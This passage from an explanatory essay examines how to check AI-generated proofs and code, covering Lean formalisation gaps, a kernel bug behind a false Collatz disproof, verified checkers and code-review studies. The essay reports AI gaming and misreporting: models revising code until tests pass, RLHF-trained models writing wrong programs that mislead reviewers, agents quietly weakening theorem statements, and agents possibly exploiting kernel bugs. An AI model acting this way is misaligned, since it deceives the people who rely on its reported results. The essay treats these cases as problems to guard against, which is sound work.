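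One is a lemma that bounds the solution of an equation, along with its first m derivatives, in terms of the derivatives of the input. The paper states that m + 4 derivatives of the input are enough, but the closest Lean theorems require m + 5. The paper's argument breaks the input into waves. If the input has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, the size of a wave with frequency k falls at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by up to kᵐ, and solving the equation multiplies it by another factor of k, which leaves 1/k³. The waves are two-dimensional, so the number with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, and the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses an estimate that needs 1/k⁴, so it requires one more derivative.

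The paper's bound for solving the equation implies that m + 4 derivatives suffice, so this mismatch is harmless. But someone has to do that calculation to know this, because the Lean code doesn't prove the paper's version.

The other mismatch is more serious. In proving that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds a term involving the difference between their pressures, using one measure of the difference between their velocities. The Lean proof splits the term up differently, uses different inequalities and reaches a bound that also involves how quickly the velocity difference changes from place to place. The paper's bound does not follow from Lean's. It is trivially true once the two solutions are known to be identical, because the term is then zero, but the written argument needs the bound to prove that they are identical.

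Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which is a weaker claim than saying it formalises the arguments. So a mathematician can rely on the main theorem, but should check any lemma taken from the paper unless the Lean code proves it in the same form. Finding the differences may not take much work. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two in just over three minutes, but the researchers then had to confirm them by hand, which they found slow.

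Translating the Lean proof back into English would start from a proof known to be correct, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. The translation would be a different argument from the one in the original paper, and somebody would still have to check that the English matched the code.

### How much the impossibility theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful AI autoformalisation is, in their summary, "harder than any computational problem". Their proof rests on an example in which a textbook author has a numbered list of polynomial equations, each containing a number n and some unknowns. The author picks an equation and defines n as the smallest natural number for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

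The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if the equation has no solution for some n. The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so r is undefined. A careless translation can still pass, because Lean's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator would have to refuse this passage, and that no algorithm can always tell when to refuse. Their proof uses the fact that for any program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So asking whether the equation has no solution for some n is the same as asking whether the program runs forever on at least one input.

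Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop. Even an oracle that always answered that question correctly wouldn't be enough here, because someone who asked it about one input after another would never finish if the program stopped on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues construct even harder passages, with no upper limit on the difficulty, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n.

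The theorem is correct, but it supports a much weaker claim than the slogan. It rules out a translator that gives a correct answer for every passage of this kind. It has no bearing on how often a translator will make mistakes on real textbooks, whose authors normally show that the objects they define exist. Similar theorems rule out an algorithm that decides every question in arithmetic, yet AI systems still prove new results in arithmetic. People have no known method for deciding all these cases either, so the theorem is no reason to prefer human translators.

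A translator can also avoid the decision by writing "if there is such an n, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", or by listing the existence of n as a separate claim for somebody to prove. Either version shows the reader exactly what the author took for granted. Finding out whether the author was right is harder, and translation doesn't normally require it. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that this changes the text, since the author asserted the equation without an "if". Most readers would probably prefer the change to a guess the translator doesn't disclose.

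Their practical warning doesn't depend on the theorem. They imagine an AI system that is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean also accepts a proof of the mistranslated sentence. Meta's textbooks failed in similarly ordinary ways, and the theorem doesn't imply that later systems must repeat those failures.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

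Buzzard's last question is whether a proof exploits a bug in the kernel. In July 2026 one did.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean proof that the conjecture is false, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a copy of the independent checker nanoda both accepted it.

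On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean developers produced a fix within an hour (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A corrected version of Lean is dated the same day.

The kernel had omitted a check on one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda performed that check, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated fault. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and a newer version without it was available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

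DeMillo and Lipton instead attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots", which would mean that a second checker adds little. De Moura's account contradicts this, as does the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), which states that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. A current copy of nanoda would presumably have rejected the disproof on the day Kumar published it.

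But DeMillo and Lipton would have been right about another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, which had copied its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel and had the same fault. Two checkers therefore give much more assurance if different people designed them separately, and keeping both up to date is worthwhile.

### Do independent checkers help?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson drew a more sceptical lesson from the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). He knew of no instance where an independent checker had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

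Paulson would rather have a smaller kernel than Lean's, which deals directly with several elaborate kinds of definition. Isabelle and related systems construct these from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a programming mistake can't produce a contradiction. He admits that this is like "breaking rocks" and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs. He recommends two of its relatives, HOL Light and HOL4, to anyone who cares about soundness above all.

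De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, contains a partial answer to it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean developers search the kernel for further faults, using an AI system that specialises in cybersecurity. They found several, and nanoda caught every one, so an independent checker can detect errors that the kernel misses. Paulson could fairly reply that these faults came from a search for bugs, and that nanoda still hadn't exposed a false theorem that anybody believed.

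The two remedies work well together. A smaller kernel is likely to have fewer faults, and a separately designed checker forces a bad proof to get past two programs with different weaknesses. Lean's developers have since adopted some of both. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how in October they were simplifying the rules the kernel has to enforce and began distributing four additional kernels with Lean. A user can recheck a project with all of them by running one command.

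### Who checks the checker?

DeMillo and Lipton think that adding checkers only lengthens the chain of things people have to trust. They cite a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained that reading a program's source code isn't enough to establish that it is safe, because the compiler that turns the code into a running program may be corrupt. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel also has to trust the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. Benjamin Friedman, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, has a related worry when he calls his own belief in Lean-checked theorems an appeal to authority.

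They are right that people always have to trust something, but they can trust fewer things, and things that are easier to test. One example is con-leche, the formally verified checker that people used on the Riemann proof. Its soundness proof gives everything con-leche accepts an interpretation in terms of sets, under which every theorem is true. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz case, at least in the algorithm.

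Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Breitner had earlier tried a checker that had to justify each step in set theory as it ran, but he gave it up because it was too slow. Con-leche's algorithm needs to be proved correct only once, and every later check is fast. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

Thompson's point still applies, since a faulty compiler could turn a correct algorithm into a faulty program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers, so a compiler fault that made con-leche accept a bad proof would be very unlikely to make con-ron accept it too.

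This is still somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept an invalid proof. However, the bug would have to affect this particular proof, and anyone can check the proof with kernels by other authors.

All of these programs rest on the assumption that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that set theory, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so further checking can't remove the assumption. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) make Werner's comparison of set theory with Lean's logic more precise. For statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which cover a large part of ordinary mathematics, Lean can prove exactly what standard set theory can prove with the added axiom that there are infinitely many "inaccessible"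 infinite sets, which are too large to construct from smaller ones.

DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". In ordinary logic, one contradiction allows a proof of anything, so a single bad lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. The danger is real, but a formal library is unusually easy to repair. Once developers have fixed a bug in the checker, they can rerun it on every stored proof. Any proof that relied on the bug fails, and the library's records show which other results depended on that proof. Voevodsky had no such checker or records when he learned that a lemma other mathematicians had used for years was wrong.

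They also argue that the volume of AI-generated proofs guarantees that most flaws will go undetected. This is much more convincing for statements, which people have to read, than for the checker. New proofs don't add code to the kernel, and each one is another chance to notice two kernels disagreeing.

A large number of proofs gives AI systems more opportunities to stumble on a bug or to look for one. In December, Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. He said some demonstrations had only appeared to show an agent doing so unprompted. This is reassuring about the systems so far, but de Moura describes AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's software, and a future system might use that skill without being asked.

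The defence against this is that many people can test the same small programs. By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for comparing checkers, had 36 checkers. Friedman may still have to rely on their authority, but strangers keep looking for errors in them and publish what they find.

This works only if outsiders have the resources to run the checks. In October de Moura wrote that the current method of rechecking with external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. He mentioned one with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Sutherland did recheck the 17.5 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof a month later, but Buzzard could compile the Fermat proof only on a machine borrowed from Anthropic, the company whose work he was checking.

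## Programs: code review, tests and proofs

Once people have checked a proof, they can leave it alone because the theorem doesn't change, but programs do change. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) described telephone software with tens of millions of lines and thousands of updates a year. Each update produces a new program to check, even if only one line is different.

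People also write down less of what a program is for. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer describing an AI-written fix to email software. The fix solved the reported problem, but the team realised only after merging it that it would have spoiled how everyone views their mail nearly all the time. People who ask for a fix to one feature don't usually specify that the inbox should stay as it was.

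People can accept a program because it tests well, even without a proof. De Millo and colleagues cite Reverse Cuthill–McKee, a method for rearranging large tables of numbers. For years programmers preferred it to the Cuthill–McKee method because it did better in trials, though nobody could prove it was better. Unlike a theorem, which a single exception makes false, a program can still be very useful if it fails only on inputs nobody supplies.

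### What a proof can promise about a machine

James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is impossible, even in theory. An algorithm, such as the rule for long division, is a logical structure, and people can prove things about it by deduction. But a running program changes the state of a physical machine. Since chips can be faulty and parts can overheat, only experience can show whether the machine behaves as its description says.

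Ten computer scientists sent the journal a letter, printed in 1989 under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in their field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. Stated this way, his thesis is hard to deny, and the ten had also pointed to papers that carefully set out the limits of proof.

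Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, quickly refutes the claim that verification is impossible. Every program meets a specification with no requirements, and the proof takes one step. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to rely on a particular machine.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a more useful answer. A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of the machine, just as Newton's theorems are about a model of the planets. The model leaves things out, but people can list its assumptions and deal with each one by testing or other means. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary.

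A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the proof relies on a false assumption. Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his book *Programming Pearls*. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that this version, and a similar one in the standard library of the programming language Java, failed on very long lists. To find the middle, the program adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. The proof assumes that whole numbers can be as large as necessary, but a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion, their sum exceeds this limit and wraps round to a negative number.

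Bentley's reasoning was correct for the numbers in his model. A proof about 32-bit numbers would have exposed the error, so a better model would have been enough. No model covers everything, though, and Fetzer is right that people can learn only from experience whether a particular chip matches its description.

### How software became reliable without proof

In 1969 Hoare published a logic for proving programs correct, so he had reason to hope that proof would turn out to be essential. By 1996, when hardly any of the software in use had been proved correct, he accepted that the problem of program correctness was "far less serious than predicted". Professionally written programs still reached customers with one to ten errors in every thousand lines. But by one count, software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths reliably traced to dependence on computers.

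Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Experienced designers reviewed projects at every stage, and programmers had to justify their decisions to colleagues. Programmers also wrote protective code that they hoped would never be needed. For example, some systems ran programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values, which extended the average time between crashes from hours to months. Research on proof helped indirectly by giving programmers clearer languages and automatic checks on data types.

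Correcting errors one at a time also worked better than Hoare would have expected. He explained that people use even general-purpose programs in very repetitive ways, so a few errors cause trouble almost immediately, while a much larger number hardly ever do. He imagined a mature system in which customers find a hundred new errors a year, each so obscure that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. The code must then contain about half a million such errors (100 × 5,000). Removing a fifth of them at a hundred a year would take a thousand years, so both customer and supplier may do better to leave them alone.

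This is reassuring about accidents but not about attacks, because an attacker can search for a strange input that triggers an obscure error and then use it repeatedly. Regehr's later essay, also titled *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, describes a world stuck with releasing software and patching it afterwards, alongside a market for ways to break in. He knew of no better solution than full formal verification of security properties, though he found proofs about real systems "almost unbelievably difficult" to produce.

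Hoare's account of testing may also fit AI systems less well than people. He thought tests are valuable mainly because they reveal weaknesses in the programmer's skills and methods. If a team's work passes severe tests the first time, the team has probably been careful with the parts the tests don't reach. That inference is much weaker for an AI agent that can run the tests and revise its code until they pass. Hoare had seen people under pressure do something similar, and recommended choosing the final tests at random at the last minute.

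### What reviewers find

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Programmers and managers most often said they reviewed code to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject, only about one in seven concerned a defect, usually a small slip in logic. Suggestions for making code tidier or easier to read were about twice as common. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a similar figure from Microsoft, where 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

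These percentages measure what reviewers comment on, not how many defects they miss. They suggest that review has done more for readability and shared knowledge than for correctness. A reviewer can see an obvious mistake in the changed lines, but has much more trouble predicting how those lines will affect a distant part of the system.

In a 2026 study, Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the developers who were already working before AI-assisted programming, 71% said their reviews now dealt more with design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In the same group, 56% said it was now harder to keep up, and 22% disagreed. The table shows some of the difficulties developers reported. The second column gives the share who met each one at least half the time, and the last two compare the present with the time before AI-assisted programming.

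| Reviewers' experience | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

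Only 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI programming tools, so they would have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. Developers also reported some improvements, saying that change descriptions were better and that authors now ignored their comments less often.

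One interviewee said he used to review trusted colleagues' code less rigorously, but now scrutinizes every change as he would an intern's. Journal referees face a similar problem when a paper's fluent prose no longer shows that its author knows the subject. Another reviewer tried to coach an author through a correction and found that the author was only passing the comments to an AI agent.

Of the reviewers surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code, and most thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. However, those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because developers with too much to review are more likely to try AI. AI review may still help, but it had not solved the problem of volume at a company where almost everyone had access to it.

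### Approval without reading

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. People may have read many of these without leaving a comment, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody read. That share includes any pull requests that were never merged into a project.

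Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers become less careful with practice. They studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests by AI agents, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

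The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this more likely reflects longer queues than more careful review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), describes the human rate as having no clear trend, which still contrasts with the rise for AI agents.

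The agents may also have written better code by the end, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically and found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. A more direct test would be to plant known bugs in AI-written changes and measure whether experienced reviewers miss more of them.

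In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found an apparently opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests. Both studies could be right, since more changes can get a reviewer while experienced reviewers look less closely.

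Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they classify the person who asked an AI agent for a change, who is often the only one to examine it. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. Counting them as the author seems right for judging whether a second person has checked the code, because whoever wrote the request may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the software needs.

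### How good is the code?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests would also satisfy maintainers, the people who look after a project. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software with tests for the solutions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

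METR made the adjustment by also showing the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. These experienced maintainers turned down nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they still judged most of them close to ready.

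Some rejected AI changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others only departed from the project's style. Unlike most human contributors, the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence about current systems. The study is better evidence that a test suite and a maintainer's review measure different things. An earlier comparison by METR (2025) also checked whether changes lacked tests or documentation. Maintainers want both, but an automatic test of the program's behaviour can't detect whether they are missing.

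Estimates of defects in AI-written code differ. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and another that 12.1% of Python files attributed to AI tools had at least one detectable weakness. Neither figure shows whether AI code is worse than human code without a comparable figure for people working on the same tasks.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares changes made by AI agents with changes made by humans. Developers undid changes by the agent Claude Code 32% less often than human changes. The study also checked, for over 60 million bug fixes, whether an AI agent had made the previous change to the same file. If agents wrote 10% of a project's changes, they would by chance have made the previous change for about 10% of its fixes. The actual share was lower than chance predicts for all three agents studied.

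This is evidence against the idea that AI agents routinely introduce more bugs than people do. It isn't proof that their code is safer, because people may give agents easier work and don't revert code whose bugs they haven't noticed. AI and people also make different mistakes. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared almost 800,000 human-written functions with AI-written ones for the same descriptions. The AI functions were about half as long and had half as many branches. Their faults, such as inputs that the function never uses, were more repetitive. Reviewers who have learned where people usually go wrong may need to check for different mistakes in AI-written code.

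AI-written code also seems to take a little more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that in 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers could easily handle that increase if the number of changes had stayed the same.

### Programs that look right to a reviewer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often reviewers approve a model's wrong programs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce answers people approve of. They gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program, and let them run it and write their own tests. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, although the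 training had hardly made the model better at the tasks.

During training, the model was rewarded when a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and no person judged the programs. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because they had noticed that their reviewers mostly relied on two or three simple tests. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all the tests the students wrote. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to depend even more on testing. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training and still made more mistakes.

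A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training setup that made it unrealistic and encouraged the model to exploit its reward. The researchers corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but Wen and colleagues' experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, and their models are long out of date. The experiment is still a useful measurement of a few students' judgement, since they accepted between 30% and 48% of the wrong programs they were shown.

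### How verified software has held up

De Millo and colleagues complained in 1979 that there was no evidence that verification worked. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, 2011) supplied some. Yang and colleagues built a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled it incorrectly. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including many in the most widely used compilers.

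They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose central part has a proof in Coq that the machine code behaves as the C program should. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts of CompCert. In about six years of processor time, it found no mistakes in the proved part of the kind it had found in every other compiler. Random testing can't rule out a bug, but the same method had found many in the other compilers.

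One of CompCert's few errors was the kind that Fetzer's argument predicts. Its model of the PowerPC chip left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that the chip doesn't have. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected such instructions.

Such a proof took a great deal of work before AI systems could write one. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls which other programs may use memory and devices) with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof in Isabelle was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 for every line of code, and took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools that later projects could reuse. Testing and use had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof exposed another 144.

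The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Klein told Paulson that people still test these assumed parts, versions of the kernel without a proof, the kernel's speed, and how it works with other software. They even test the proved code to check that its specification matches what users expect, which the proof takes for granted.

Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, compares a verification to a building inspector's certificate. The owner doesn't read the list of checks, so De Millo and colleagues miss the purpose of a verification when they object that nobody would read one. Someone who relies on a verified program has to trust the checker instead of every line of the program.

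In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs that such checks miss in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate their work.

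Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk and other outside software. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but Chapar's network software can deliver duplicates. Two bugs were in the verification tools, and one of them could make a tool report success when the underlying prover had crashed. The other three were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so a version that sometimes repeated a request could still pass verification.

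Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing toolkit for the places where verified and unverified code meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Tests suit this job because the assumptions are few and people can state them. Testing each whole system would have put most of the effort into code where they found no bugs.

### A useless program that meets its specification

Here is the earlier example of a sorting specification that is too weak, written out in Lean. It asks only for ascending order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets it:

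```
def uselessSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem uselessSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (uselessSort xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

`List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that every item is less than or equal to each item after it. The last line is the basic fact that an empty list satisfies any condition on pairs, because it has no pairs.

Adding a requirement doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The next table shows what a perverse program could return for the list 3, 1, 1 under specifications that look increasingly reasonable.

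| What the specification requires | Permitted output | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | An empty list | Ignores its input |
| Ascending order and the same length | 0, 0, 0 | Replaces every item with zero |
| Ascending order and the same values, however often each occurs | 1, 3 | Drops repeated items |
| Ascending order, the same length and the same values | 1, 3, 3 | Drops repeats, then fills the gap with the largest value |
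| Ascending order, and each value occurs as often as in the input | 1, 1, 3 | Sorts the list |

A reader could easily approve the fourth specification. One way to catch its flaw is to ask for a proof that the specification permits only one output for each input. The first four specifications fail this check, and the last passes. The check works for any task with exactly one right answer, but not for tasks such as designing a timetable, where many answers are acceptable.

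Even the last specification doesn't limit running time. A program could satisfy it by trying every possible order of the list until it found one that was ascending. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a machine that tried a billion a second could take 77 years. The program provably meets the specification, but any ordinary test would expose its slowness on the first long list.

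### AI systems that write the program and the proof

These weaknesses matter more when an AI system writes both the code and its proof, because it may find the easiest program that a specification allows. Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues call this task "vericoding" in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked general-purpose language models for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose automatic prover fills in many steps. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean.

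Those scores are from September 2025, a year before an AI system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so they are now a lower limit on what AI can do. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best models had already improved from 68% to 96% in about a year. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, so its scores don't measure how well AI systems write them.

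Claude's Lean version of the compression library zlib, which de Moura offered as evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce, has since been tested much as CompCert was. Kiran Gopinathan, who later exposed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, had an AI agent run it on many malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the verified compression code, but it found that the code for opening archives, which had no proof, accepted a file's stated size without checking it. A tiny malicious file could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash.

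The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime's size calculation could overflow, much as the sum did in the binary search. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. The theorem about compression was still true, but it described a machine on which that calculation never overflows.

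## Which mix of checking and review can keep up

Someone who reads a page of mathematics every ten minutes, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 21 years to read 250,000 pages, the length Alpöge jokingly gave for the written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 60,000 pages he later admitted to would take five years. At 200 lines an hour, the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take one person about 32 years. Thirty-two people could share the work and finish in about a year, but the AI system wrote the proof in 11 days.

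People can save most of this time by reading only the lines that give a theorem its meaning. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 250,000 lines, which would take 1,250 hours to read at the same speed, while the 5,600 lines of definitions would take 28 hours. The saving is far larger for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement unfolds to four lines of definitions in Mathlib, according to *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026).

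Referees usually spend eight to ten hours on a paper, so reviewing the 432 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release that have no Lean code would take one referee about 3,900 hours, or two working years. About 250 other manuscripts have a Lean proof of their main theorem. A specialist who needed an hour to compare each formal statement with its paper would finish these in about six weeks. The hour is a guess, since Buzzard needed under five minutes to check the answer to Grothendieck's question, while checking the 10,000 lines behind the proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture would take 50 hours.

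Mathematicians already combine several kinds of checking, and could add random audits. The times below are rough.

| Layer of checking | What it catches | What it misses | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approve the formal statement before the search for a proof | Wrong statements, and later attempts to weaken them | Mistakes the reviewer doesn't notice | Minutes to days per statement |
| Software compares the proof with that statement, lists its axioms and runs a second checker | Gaps, extra assumptions, a swapped statement, many kernel bugs | An unfaithful statement | A few minutes, plus computing |
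| AI systems from another developer review the work | Many slips in statements and prose | Errors that both systems tend to make | Time to sort good objections from bad ones |
| People read the whole argument | Errors in prose, poor explanations | Some errors in steps that look routine | Hours to months per result |
| People audit a random sample | A high error rate in a collection | Rare errors | 300 readings for a 1% bound |
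| A public label records who checked what | Nothing by itself, but it warns readers what remains unchecked | Later changes, unless the label expires | Minutes per result |

### Settling the statement first

The mathematician Scott Armstrong formalises research papers with AI agents. Before any work on the proofs begins, the paper's author approves a small set of key statements, which Armstrong then freezes. If one turns out to be wrong, he replaces it with a new version that the author must also approve. As Clason and colleagues explain, this stops an agent from quietly weakening a statement to make it easier to prove.

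Contributors to DeepMind's Formal Conjectures also write the statement first, because the problems are unsolved. On the site behind Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization*, a "captain" divides a paper or textbook result into small Lean statements, and AI agents then try to prove them. The site lists 101 completed projects and 27 open ones, and labels some of them "Reviewed".

Writing these statements takes judgement. One Prove2Me project concerns a bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices. The original paper's constructions approach certain values in the limit, but Prove2Me's definition requires a finite construction that reaches a value. The captain therefore asks for every value strictly below each limit, which is enough to prove the final bound. Asking for the limits themselves would have required more than the paper proves. A reviewer has to know the subject to see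 that using values below the limits is harmless, while using the limits would not be.

Clason and colleagues worked in the opposite order on AutoIP, a Lean library about inverse problems, which involve inferring a cause from noisy measurements, such as reconstructing an image from a medical scan. AI agents wrote the Lean code, and the researchers reviewed statements only after the agents had proved them. This saved the researchers from reading statements that were later discarded. But an awkward definition of one central concept spread through the library before anyone noticed, and repairing it took several hours of computing. Reviewing late was probably still worthwhile for textbook material, because an agent's time costs less than a specialist's.

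They also found an easy way to test theorem statements. For each one, a simple program generates two tasks: give an example where the theorem's assumptions hold, and another where they fail. If no example satisfies the assumptions, the theorem applies to nothing. AI agents must complete both tasks with proofs that Lean accepts.

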